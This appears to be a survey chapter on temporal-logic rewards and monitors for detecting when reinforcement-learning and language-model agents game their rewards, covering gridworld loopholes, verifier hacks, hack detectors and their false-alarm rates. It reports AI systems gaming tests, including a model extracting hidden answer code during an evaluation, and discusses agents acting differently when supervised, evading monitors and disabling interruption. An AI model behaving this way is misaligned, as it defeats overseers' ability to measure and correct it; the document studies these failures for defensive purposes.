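An agent can satisfy a formula on every trace and still do something its designer didn't want, because the formula or its labels may be wrong. In that case, better rewards and more training only make the agent satisfy the wrong formula more reliably. But handwritten rewards are often wrong too, and in some cases a formula or a reward machine fixes them.

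### Paying for checkpoints in order

Boat Race, an environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, is a small copy of the CoastRunners problem from OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*. CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets instead of for progress around the course.

The track in Boat Race is a ring of eight squares, with an arrow tile in the middle of each side and a plain square at each corner. The agent should sail clockwise. It gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and it loses 1 on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps.

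A boat that sails clockwise from the top left corner enters an arrow tile on every odd step, so its rewards are 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on, for a total of 50. A boat that moves back and forth between that corner and the first arrow tile gets the same sequence, so the two have equal returns under any discount factor. The hidden performance measure of Leike and colleagues distinguishes them because it counts clockwise steps minus anticlockwise ones.

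A reward machine with four states can keep the same reward amounts but give them only for checkpoints reached in order. The order is the top arrow tile, then the right, bottom and left ones, after which the cycle repeats. The next tile in the order gives a reward of 3, and any other tile gives no reward.

| Behaviour for 100 steps | Original reward | Checkpoint machine | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|
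| clockwise laps | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| back and forth on the top tile | 50 | −97 | 0 |
| anticlockwise laps | −100 | −52 | −100 |

The machine removes the loophole but has a flaw, as the last row shows. A boat going anticlockwise still reaches the expected tile every six steps, so about three laps in the wrong direction count as one correct round. The formula F(top ∧ F(right ∧ F(bottom ∧ F left))) has the same flaw, because it allows visits to other tiles in between. To prevent this, the machine could stop giving rewards if the boat reaches any arrow tile other than the expected one or the one it reached last.

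Boat Race doesn't need a reward with memory. In Leike and colleagues' code, the hidden measure depends only on the boat's previous and current squares, so a Markovian reward could use the same rule. A penalty of 3 for leaving an arrow tile backwards would also work. But a designer would add that penalty only after noticing the loophole, whereas someone who writes "top, right, bottom, left" to describe a lap closes the loophole without having thought of it. The best argument for formulas is that they encourage designers to describe the task itself instead of something that usually accompanies it.

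In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on the original reward in a text version of the grid. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with a reward of about 22 and a hidden performance near 0. If the training episodes lasted 50 steps, as in the evaluations of untrained models, the highest possible reward was 25. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the models settled on the back-and-forth loop before finding the lap. But the two behaviours earn the same reward, so the reward would not have favoured laps even if a model had tried both.

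The intention can also be stated in plain words. When an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, was told to complete laps, its hidden performance rose from −9 to 22, out of a possible 50.

### A requirement nobody wrote down

In the Sokoban environment, an agent has to reach a goal, but a box blocks its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it cannot be moved again. A route two steps longer pushes the box sideways and leaves it movable. The visible reward is 50 for reaching the goal and −1 per step, so the shorter route scores 2 points higher. The hidden measure also subtracts 10 for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a continuous wall, so the longer route scores higher on that measure.

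A formula can include this requirement as F *goal* ∧ G ¬*corner*, and Adalat and Belardinelli's specification contains a similar clause, G ¬*wall_penalty*. Both work because someone knew beforehand that the box mattered. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the game to language models in a prompt that deliberately contains no safety terms. A formula based on that prompt alone would be F *goal*, and its monitor would accept a run that reaches the goal after pushing the box into a corner.

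Leike and colleagues call listing all such constraints laborious and brittle, and they want agents to have a general tendency to avoid irreversible effects. LTLf can't express this directly, because an LTLf formula is true or false of a single trace, and whether the agent could still push the box back depends on continuations that never happened. If the box were glued to the floor after the last push, the trace would be the same, so every LTLf formula would have the same value. Branching-time logics can express reversibility, for example as "from every reachable state, some continuation returns the box to its starting position", but checking this requires a model of the environment as well as the trace. The designer of an LTLf monitor therefore has to work out in advance which positions are irreversible and label them.

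Even when designers foresee a constraint, they can implement it incorrectly. The changelog for Leike and colleagues' environments records a correction to Sokoban's wall-penalty calculation in October 2020, almost three years after the paper appeared.

Forbidding all irreversible events wouldn't work either. In the same collection, a conveyor belt carries a vase in one version and a plate of sushi in another. At the end of the belt, the vase breaks and a person eats the sushi. Both events are irreversible, but the agent should prevent only the first, so a formula that treats them alike is wrong in one of the two versions.

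### True because nothing happened

Suppose the delivery robot must answer every order with a delivery. The formula is G(r → F b), where r is an order and b is a delivery. Every trace without orders satisfies this formula, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. The robot can therefore satisfy it by parking outside radio range, where no order can reach it.

Vacuity checking tests whether each part of a formula makes a difference. Kupferman and Vardi's general method replaces one part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. If the formula still holds, that part was irrelevant. Here, replacing F b with "false" turns the formula into G ¬r:

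| Trace | G(r → F b) | G ¬r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {r}, {}, {b} | true | false | satisfied by a delivery |
| {}, {}, {} | true | true | satisfied vacuously |
| {r}, {}, {} | false | false | violated |

Beer, Ben-David and colleagues introduced vacuity checks, which detect trivially true formulas, for hardware designs at IBM. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), they reported that about 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs of a new design, and that trivial truth always indicated a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment.

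They checked all the behaviours of a design together. A single trace is weaker evidence, because a day without orders may just be a quiet day. The test can also flag harmless traces. On the trace {r}, {}, {b}, replacing r with "true" gives G F b, which also holds because the delivery comes last, so r appears not to matter. But r does matter, since the trace {r}, {b}, {} satisfies the original formula and not G F b. Someone checking a robot should therefore look at many traces and ask whether orders are rarer than they would be without the robot's influence. Adding "at least one order arrives" to the reward would be a poor fix, because it would penalise the robot for quiet days.

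### Making an assumption false

Designers often write specifications of the form "if the environment behaves as expected, the system reaches its goal". A robot can't deliver through a door that never opens, so its formula might be

G F *open* → G F b

or, in words: if the door opens infinitely often, the robot delivers infinitely often. But the robot can also satisfy this formula by standing in the doorway so that the door can't open.

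Suppose a policy that behaves as intended satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, because the robot sometimes breaks down while the door keeps working. If blocking the door always succeeds, it satisfies the formula with probability 1. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfaction then learns to block the door, even if its reward represents the formula exactly. This differs from reward faults like the one in Island Navigation, where the reward favours violating the formula.

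Requiring both halves, G F *open* ∧ G F b, would remove the incentive. But no policy could satisfy the formula if the door broke on its own, and the robot would have a reason to force the door open.

*Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) proposes a better repair. Synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a formula, and GR(1) is a class of formulas that includes the door example. The method adds a condition called non-conflictingness, which requires that the controller never leave the environment unable to fulfil its recurring assumptions. Permanently blocking the door violates this condition. If an environment would meet its assumptions on its own, the resulting controller ensures that both the assumptions and the goals hold. The algorithm uses four nested fixed-point computations instead of the usual three but has the same asymptotic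 complexity.

The method requires a finite model of the interaction between the controller and its environment, which a reinforcement-learning agent usually lacks. A monitor that reads only the trace can't check the condition either, because it can detect that the door didn't open but not whether it would have opened if the robot had stood elsewhere. As with the box in the corner, the requirement concerns what else could have happened. A vacuity check is still useful as a warning, because the formula remains true even if its delivery half is replaced with "false".

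### Wrong labels

All these formulas assume that the labels are correct. Leike and colleagues' tomato-watering environment is an example where they could be wrong. The agent has to keep tomato plants watered, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward counts the tomatoes that look watered to the agent, and they all look watered when the agent puts a bucket over its head. If the label came from the same observation, a formula such as G *all_watered* would be true for as long as the agent kept the bucket on. Adding "until" or "eventually" wouldn't help, because a formula can't correct the labels it is evaluated on.

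Labels can also be wrong without any tampering. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor detects 99% of real coffee machines and gives a false alarm on 1% of other squares. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the office, it would produce 198 correct detections from the 200 visits to coffee machines and 106 false alarms from the other 10,600 visits. Only 198 of the 304 detections, or 65%, would be correct.

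Temporal operators make labeling errors worse because they combine the labels of many steps. If a water sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of dry steps, independently each time, a robot that stays dry for 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. G ¬w would then be false for most of the traces that should satisfy it. A false detection of the parcel would move a reward machine from "searching" to "carrying" too early, and the machine would have no transition back.

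Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, learns both the reward machine and the policy from noisy labels:

1. It converts each sensor reading into a probability, such as 0.65 for coffee.
2. It draws several definite traces from these probabilities.
3. A logic-learning program looks for a small reward machine that fits the traces, giving more weight to the less uncertain ones.
4. The agent trains with this machine, and the program learns a new one when the agent produces a trace that the current machine probably doesn't explain.

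Because the labels are uncertain, the method keeps a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. Parac and colleagues report that, at various noise levels, the method performed about as well as methods with handcrafted reward machines and better than a recurrent network.

The method relies on the strong assumptions that the agent always knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person judges the outcome. The main reward is therefore correct even if the labels are wrong. In tomato watering, by contrast, the reward is computed from the corrupted observation.

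The second assumption is that the probability of an event depends only on its own sensor's current reading. Suppose a brown stain on the floor triggers the coffee sensor every time. If the agent steps on it three times, a calculation that treats the readings as independent puts the probability of having found coffee at 1 − 0.35³, or 96%. An agent whose reward depended on that probability could earn reward by repeatedly crossing the stain. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), Andrew Li, Zizhao Chen and colleagues warned about errors from this kind of updating. One of their alternatives trains a model to estimate the reward machine's state from the whole history, so it can learn that repeated readings of the same spot add little evidence.

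### Can people tell when a formula is wrong?

Adalat and Belardinelli write that temporal-logic rewards can reduce manual engineering and improve interpretability. Hahn and colleagues describe formal specification languages as unambiguous and intuitive. The languages are unambiguous by definition, since their semantics fix the value of every formula on every trace. Several experiments have tested whether people find them intuitive.

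In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how researchers and students understand LTL. Over two years, they ran three written surveys and one round in which participants thought aloud. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether traces satisfied a formula. They made the most mistakes translating English into formulas, which is what a designer has to do.

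A typical mistake is to leave out the "always" operator, G. Someone who wants every order (r) to lead to a delivery (b) might write r → F b instead of G(r → F b). The first formula covers only an order in the first state, so the trace {}, {r}, {} satisfies it even though the robot ignores the order in the second state.

A second paper, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), added surveys on LTLf among three groups who already knew LTL and found that even experts made mistakes.

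In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested whether people can check a specification that somebody else has written. They asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether constraints in signal temporal logic would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants' average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve specifications, so they judged valid ones more accurately than invalid ones. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and those familiar with formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

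The bias towards approval is the most worrying result here, because the purpose of such a check is to find the invalid specifications.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether active learning, a teaching method in which people work on the material instead of only reading it, would help. It compared no active learning, active learning, and active learning with feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three conditions didn't differ significantly.

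Published specifications contain similar errors. In Taxi, Adalat and Belardinelli want to penalise an agent that tries to drop off a passenger it doesn't have. For the Boolean monitor, they attach −50 to

G(*act_drop_off* ∧ ¬*has_passenger*)

which is true only while *every* step so far has been an illegal drop-off. After one ordinary move, the formula is permanently false and the penalty never applies again. Their quantitative monitor uses F G instead, which on a finite trace depends only on the latest step and so gives the intended penalty. This difference may have contributed to the Boolean monitor's lower score in Taxi, although the two specifications differ in other ways too. Like the swapped branches in Donnelly and colleagues' counting formula, the mistake is only a few characters long.

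### Translating from English

If people make most of their mistakes when turning English into formulas, a language model could do that step for them. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) restricts the model at each step to the few symbols that the grammar allows. Compared with earlier methods, this raised the accuracy of complete translations by about 5% on average, and by about 14% on subject areas absent from the training data. The restriction prevents malformed output, but the model can still produce a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning, such as r → F b.

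*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English et al., 2025) reports that the best systems are nearly perfect on existing benchmarks, but that these benchmarks measure only the logical structure and not whether a system can connect the atoms to a new environment. A system could correctly translate "never enter the water" as G ¬w and still attach w to the wrong squares. The paper therefore introduces a benchmark with three environments and example traces, so that others can test a translated formula against behaviour.

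Both kinds of benchmark start from a sentence that already expresses what the user wants. If the user instead asks a robot to reach the goal without mentioning the box, F *goal* translates the request exactly, but the robot may still push the box into the corner.

The claim that formulas reduce misspecification therefore has only partial support. Boat Race illustrates how describing the task directly can close a loophole that nobody had noticed. But the studies of human understanding give little reason to expect designers or reviewers to find errors by reading formulas. These studies had no comparison group that wrote or checked numerical rewards, so they can't establish whether people make more mistakes with formulas or with numerical rewards.

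Anyone can evaluate a formula on a short trace without training an agent, which is a practical advantage. A two-step trace, with an ordinary move followed by an illegal drop-off, is enough to expose the mistake in the Taxi penalty. The formula is false on this trace, so the agent receives no penalty. This kind of test reveals a missing requirement only if somebody thinks to include a trace that violates it, such as one where the agent reaches the goal but leaves the box in a corner.

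## How can a monitor detect that reward and intended behaviour have come apart?

If a reward and a formula agree, an agent that learns to earn more reward should also satisfy the formula more often. An independent monitor, whose verdicts don't affect the reward, can check this by recording a verdict for each episode alongside the episode's return. Episodes that earn a high return but violate the formula count as an alarm, as does an association between returns and verdicts that weakens during training.

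### Comparing returns with verdicts

Each episode falls into one of four groups:

| | Formula satisfied | Formula violated |
|---|---|---|
| High return | reward and formula agree | the reward favours something the formula forbids |
| Low return | the reward undervalues what the formula requires | the agent probably hasn't learned the task yet |

A practical threshold for a "high" return is the return of a trace that a person has checked and accepted. If an episode that violates the formula has a higher return than this trace, the reward ranks the two in the wrong order, and more training won't correct the ranking.

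A full check has five steps:

1. Someone writes the properties from a description of the task, without consulting the reward. Ideally, the labels also come from different sensors.
2. The training program logs the labels of every step, so that people can later evaluate properties they hadn't thought of at first.
3. At regular checkpoints, the program runs the current policy without exploratory random actions. It records the return and a separate verdict for each property.
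4. A statistical test determines whether high-return violations have become more common, or the association between return and verdict weaker, by more than chance would explain.
5. People inspect the flagged traces and a random sample of the others. The flagged traces show whether the alarms are right, and the others may reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

The goal-avoiding policy in Island Navigation is a good test case. With Adalat and Belardinelli's printed weights, and if the goal ends the episode, staying dry for 100 steps returns 990 and going straight to the goal returns 377. The independent monitor can check F *at_goal* ∧ G ¬*in_water*, which uses the same two formulas as the reward, because the fault lies in how the reward pays for them. Suppose the program runs 100 episodes at each of three checkpoints, with these invented counts:

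| Episode | Return | Verdict | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drowns on the third step | 188 | false | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| goes straight to the goal | 377 | true | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| stays dry for 100 steps | 990 | false | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| *Average return* | | | 325 | 665 | 990 |
| *Share satisfying the formula* | | | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| *Average return of satisfying minus violating episodes* | | | +74 | −479 | undefined |

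At the middle checkpoint, episodes that satisfy the formula now earn far less than those that violate it, which is an early warning of the failure at the late checkpoint. Separate learning curves would miss this because the average return and the satisfaction rate have both risen. At the late checkpoint, all 100 episodes violate the formula, so the association between return and satisfaction can't be calculated, and the monitor has to flag the high-return violations instead. Checking the two conditions separately shows that the agent avoids the water but never reaches the goal, since G ¬*in_water* is true in every late episode and F *at_goal* is false in every one.

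Detecting smaller changes takes more episodes. With 100 episodes per checkpoint, a fall in the satisfaction rate from 40% to 30% is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily happen by chance. With 1,000 episodes, the same fall is about 4.7 standard errors. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If the true rate never changes, testing 60 checkpoints at a 5% false-alarm rate will produce three false alarms on average.

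The hidden performance function in *AI Safety Gridworlds* is a precursor of this method. Leike and colleagues call a task a robustness problem if the reward and the performance function are identical and a specification problem if they differ. A poor performance score means that the agent hasn't learned well enough in a robustness problem, but in a specification problem it can mean that the agent has learned exactly the behaviour the reward function rewards. The two learning algorithms they tested optimised the visible reward quite well in the specification problems but scored poorly on the hidden performance function.

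In those experiments, the performance function defines what the designers want. Outside a test environment nobody has such a function, because it is only implicit in the desired behaviour. A temporal logic formula can replace it, but covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down.

### Which part of the task failed?

A false verdict for a whole episode doesn't show what went wrong. *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* (Brindise, Posada-Moreno et al., 2024) gives each temporal rule a status at every step of a finished trace. A rule is "active" while something must still happen in the trace to satisfy it, "satisfied" at the step that completes it, and "inactive" at other steps. If the trace as a whole breaks the rule, the rule is "violated". For example, on the trace {}, {a}, {}, {b}, the rule F a is active, satisfied, inactive and inactive,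 in that order.

This method, called rule status assessment, was applied to an agent learning to collect a key, open a door and reach a treasure chest. The agent earned 50 for the key, 50 for the door and 100 for the chest. After each training iteration, the policy was saved and run 100 times. The learning curve improved around iteration 20, and checking the rule G(*key* → F *open_door*), which requires the agent to eventually open the door whenever it has taken the key, helps explain why. In 25 traces from that iteration, the agent failed to reach the key in 4, took the key but never opened the door in 20, and opened the door in 1. By iteration 40, it opened the door after taking the key in 11 of 25 traces, and in 7 of those it needed at most ten steps.

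The four traces without a key satisfy the rule only vacuously. They would count as successes under an ordinary verdict, but the rule's status is "inactive" throughout, which distinguishes them from the trace where the agent opened the door.

Averages can also mislead. At iteration 32, the agent reached the treasure earlier on average than it opened the door, although it can't reach the treasure until the door is open. This happened because the two averages cover different traces. Only two of the 100 traces reached the treasure, both at around step 26, while most of those that opened the door did so at about step 25 or much later.

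In a second experiment, the method explained a Minecraft agent's progress in a 3,400-step trace. At step 600, the rule for making a stone pickaxe was still active, and the status of the rule's parts showed that the agent had a stick but no stone. Each such query took about 2.5 seconds.

Under the printed definition of rule status assessment, a rule that a trace violates has the status "violated" at every step, so the status alone doesn't show where the violation happened. For a rule like G ¬w, a monitor with four verdicts locates the violation better. Rule status assessment also needs the complete trace, so it can't raise an alarm during an episode. In the treasure experiment, the agent was rewarded for the same events that the rules described. The experiment therefore shows that the method can explain slow learning, but it didn't test the method on an agent that got a high reward by breaking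 a rule.

### Two worlds with the same training record

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no monitor can guarantee to detect that reward and intended behaviour have diverged from the training data alone, without a separate formula. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a way of training language models in which an automatic check, the verifier, gives a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts and 0 for each answer it rejects. The verifier might, for example, run a program against some tests. They assume that it accepts all correct answers but may also accept wrong ones, which they call hacks.

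The monitor has access to the entire training record: every prompt, answer and reward, and also the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. The only thing missing is any information about correctness beyond the verifier's decisions. Suppose there are three possible answers to a question, and compare three worlds that differ only in which answers are correct:

| Answer | Reward | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 |
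|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | correct | correct | hack |
| B | 1 | correct | hack | correct |
| C | 0 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The first result is that no monitor can distinguish World 0, which has no hacks, from World 1. The proof compares a training run in each world, with the same random choices in both:

1. Both runs start with the same model, so their records agree at the start.
2. If the records agree up to some step, the training program selects the same prompt in both worlds and the model gives the same answer. The verifier pays the same reward, because the reward doesn't depend on which world it is. The program therefore makes the same update, and the records still agree after the step.
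3. By induction, the records agree forever. The monitor computes its alarm from the record, so it raises the alarm in both worlds or in neither.

An alarm is right in World 1 and wrong in World 0, so averaged over the random choices, the monitor's detection rate in World 1 equals its false-alarm rate in World 0, and a longer record doesn't help.

Knowing that hacks exist rules out World 0 but not World 1 or World 2. These two worlds produce the same record but have opposite labels for each accepted answer. Any prediction about answer A is right in one and wrong in the other, so the monitor's error probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, and at least one of them is one half or more.

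The third result concerns changing the training so that hacks become less likely and correct answers don't. In World 1, this means making B less likely but not A, and in World 2 it means the reverse. A training program that uses only the record makes the same change in both worlds, so it can't do this in both. The same limit applies to common safeguards such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

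These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible assignment of correct answers, but they don't imply that all monitors fail on all tasks. Moya and colleagues point out that knowledge of the task can exclude some of the worlds, and then the proof no longer applies.

In one of their experiments, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace all the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The rewards alone don't reveal the errors, but anyone who knows that every digit matters can find them.

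Correctness can fall as the reward rises, even after a good start. If the verifier accepts 60% of answers and 30% of those are hacks, 42% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 80% and the share of hacks to 50%, the reward rises but only 40% of all answers are correct. In a simpler simulated task, correctness rose along with the reward when hacks made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. With 30%, it rose at first and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout.

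### What a formula adds

Moya and colleagues supplied the missing information by auditing accepted answers to check whether they were correct. They used the results to make hacks less likely while still increasing the verifier's acceptance rate. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of test answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

A separately written formula gives more general information. If correct behaviour always satisfies the formula, any rewarded trace that violates it must be a hack. If the answers in the table were traces, with A satisfying the formula and B violating it, only World 1 would fit, provided that at least one rewarded answer is correct.

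If both traces satisfy the formula, it excludes none of the three worlds. The original proof still works, with "rewarded and satisfying the formula" in place of "rewarded". Moya and colleagues don't discuss temporal formulas, but this follows from their argument. So a monitor for a formula can detect a gap between the reward and the formula, but not one between the formula and the intention.

For the delivery robot, a monitor for the formula F(a ∧ F b) flags a trip to the house without a visit to the depot as a hack. It can't flag a trip on which the robot drops the parcel halfway, because the reward and the verdict are the same as for a real delivery. Detecting the dropped parcel requires more information, such as a photograph of the doorstep.

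The monitor's formula also has to differ from the reward. If the agent earns 1 at the end of the episode for satisfying a formula and 0 otherwise, a monitor that checks the same formula with the same labels reports a violation exactly when the reward is 0. It can show that the agent hasn't learned, but never that the reward is wrong. If a mistake in the formula or its labels makes some correct behaviour violate the formula, some of the monitor's alarms will be false.

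### Detectors without formulas

Other detectors rely on assumptions about what gaming looks like. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed treating the problem as anomaly detection, by looking for policies that behave unusually. Moya and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues' experiments as evidence that more capable models can widen the gap between the reward and what its designers intended.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a detector can find when gaming begins. They trained a language model on scores from a second language model, which graded answers against a list of criteria. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the score for answers with a superficial feature, such as self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could track the gap between the two scores.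 They counted gaming as starting at the first step where both this gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. Because the choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common result.

Gaming developed in six of eight training runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier in runs where the feature was more strongly associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. If the feature and good answers are associated at first, an early comparison of reward and quality would not reveal a problem.

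The detector was a language-model agent that could compare answers from different stages of training and run its own calculations. It had access to the prompts, answers, total scores and grading criteria, but not to the score without the bonus. The best version's estimates differed from the reference onset by 20 steps on average and 82 at most. Two simpler monitors that examined each training step in isolation found no gaming in three of the six runs.

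This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because a language model already has substantial information about what makes an answer good and has access to the grading criteria. The comparison covers only runs in which gaming occurred, so it measures how accurately the detectors identify when gaming began, not how often they raise false alarms.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, instead classified single traces of agents working on command-line tasks. They used labelled traces to train a small neural network, with about 14 million parameters, on a laptop. Its AUC was 0.947, meaning it scored a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen clean trace 94.7% of the time. At a threshold where 5% of clean traces caused false alarms, it detected 83% of hacks. GPT-5.4, a large language model tested on a slightly easier set of clean traces, had a similar AUC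 of 0.951 and detected 71% of hacks, at an estimated cost per trace about 10,000 times higher.

The small network depended heavily on what the agents wrote about their work. When the researchers removed this text and left only the commands and their output, the AUC fell to 0.62. A network trained without the text from the start reached 0.76 and detected 23% of hacks.

The way the data was produced may have made the task easier. The hacks came from agents instructed to cheat, and a language model then rewrote their messages to remove references to those instructions. The clean traces were not rewritten, so the network may have partly learned to recognise the rewriter's style. Rewriting the clean traces in the same way and checking whether false alarms increase would test this. GPT-5.4 was not trained on these labels, so its result suggests that the text also contains real evidence of hacking.

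The network is also easy to fool. In one artificial sequence, changing a single token (a short piece of text) raised the estimated probability of a hack from 0.003 to 0.877. More generally, monitors that read a model's stated reasoning can miss reward hacking. In the experiments in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), such a monitor flagged only 18% of hacking attempts on average.

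### How many alarms are right?

A detection rate of 83% with 5% false alarms sounds reliable but, as with the coffee sensor, the share of alarms that are right also depends on how common the real cases are. About a third of Belenky and colleagues' test traces were hacks. The next table compares their test set with 10,000 episodes of which 1% are gamed:

| | Test set | 1% gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed episodes | 223 | 100 |
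| of these, flagged | 185 | 83 |
| Clean episodes | 467 | 9,900 |
| of these, flagged | 23 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 89% | 14% |

With 1% gamed, about six out of seven alarms are false, even though the detector's error rates have not changed. Making half of all alarms correct at the same detection rate would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.8%.

Such a detector can still save work, because one in seven flagged traces contains a hack, compared with one in a hundred traces in a random sample. But it would be a poor basis for punishing the agent or stopping it automatically. The same calculation applies to a formula monitor whose labels are sometimes wrong. If label errors make 5% of good traces look like violations, most alarms will be false when real violations are rare.

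Even when a monitor correctly flags an episode, evaluators must still decide how to count it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task's rules forbid. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic agent setup.

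| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting these attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under all three methods.

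### Keeping the monitor independent

Suppose the delivery robot's reward depends on the robot's position, while an independent monitor uses a scale on the doorstep to check for the parcel. If the robot drops the parcel halfway and continues to the house, it earns the reward, but the scale registers nothing and the monitor reports a violation. If the designer then adds the monitor's verdict to the reward, the robot could learn to carry the parcel all the way, or it could learn to stand on the scale. The monitor would report a delivery in both cases.

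Before the monitor became the reward, the robot had no incentive to influence the scale, so a reading was good evidence of a parcel. Training now favours any behaviour that produces the reading, even without a parcel. The monitor may well be a better reward than the old one, but the designer needs another way to check the result.

This is why it makes sense to hold some properties out of training, as machine-learning researchers do with test data. The designer could reward the reading on the scale and hold out the customer's confirmation that the parcel has arrived. The held-out property should have its own source of labels, because if both properties relied on the scale, the robot could satisfy both by standing on it. However, training then doesn't directly reward the agent for satisfying the held-out property. A designer with only one good sensor for an important requirement has to choose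 whether to use it for training or for the check.

A monitor's verdict can also influence training without being part of the reward. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of passing a bad policy, and a team retrains with new settings until a policy passes. If the first 20 policies are all bad, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The team is then selecting for policies that the monitor fails to catch. It could avoid this by running a final check on a property that it didn't use in the selection.

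METR found it reassuring that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. It partly credits OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

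The agent also shouldn't be able to tell when someone is checking it. In one of Leike and colleagues' environments, a supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. The agent is penalised for stepping on a certain tile only when the supervisor is present. An agent that avoids the tile in supervised episodes and uses it in the others would pass every check made under supervision, so an independent monitor has to cover both kinds of episode.

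### Detecting violations and preventing them

A monitor can report a violation, but preventing one requires a shield, a program between the agent and its environment that replaces any action that would break a safety rule. If the delivery robot stands beside the stream and chooses to step in, the shield could make it stay where it is.

A shield needs more information than a monitor because it has to predict the label w before the robot moves, whereas the monitor can wait for w to appear. On an icy slope, the shield may have to act several steps earlier, while the robot can still stop. It therefore needs a model of at least the parts of the environment that affect safety. A shield also works only for requirements that an agent can break at a definite moment. Blocking bad moves can keep the robot out of the water, but it can't make the robot deliver the parcel, because the robot can stand still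 without making a bad move.

Labelling mistakes also affect monitors and shields differently. If a label wrongly marks a dry square as water, a monitor raises a false alarm, which somebody wastes time checking. A shield using the same label keeps the robot off the square, which may block the only route to the house.

A shield can also hide a faulty reward. It keeps the delivery robot dry even when wading would earn more reward, so an independent monitor for G ¬w detects no violations, but the robot may wade if the shield fails. The shield should therefore log every action it replaces. Repeated attempts to enter the water, like a high return with a false verdict, are a warning that the reward may not match the intended behaviour.

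Connecting a monitor to an off switch is a simpler form of enforcement, but the monitor then affects the agent's return even if its verdict is not part of the reward. Leike and colleagues built an environment for this problem in which the agent has to pass through a cell that, half the time, holds it in place until the episode ends. The agent can disable this mechanism by taking a detour to press a button. An agent that maximises return presses the button, but the designers want one that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

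One proposed solution is to replace the agent's actions during an interruption instead of freezing the agent. According to Leike and colleagues, a Q-learning agent then has no incentive to avoid interruption, because what it learns doesn't depend on which policy chose the actions.

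## How well do temporal monitors work on language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, such as a file reader or a payment service, and reading the results. Its trace is the list of these calls, their results, and the messages to and from the user. Temporal formulas apply to this trace as they do to a robot's route. For example, a formula can require an approval before any refund, just as it can require a robot to collect an item before delivering it.

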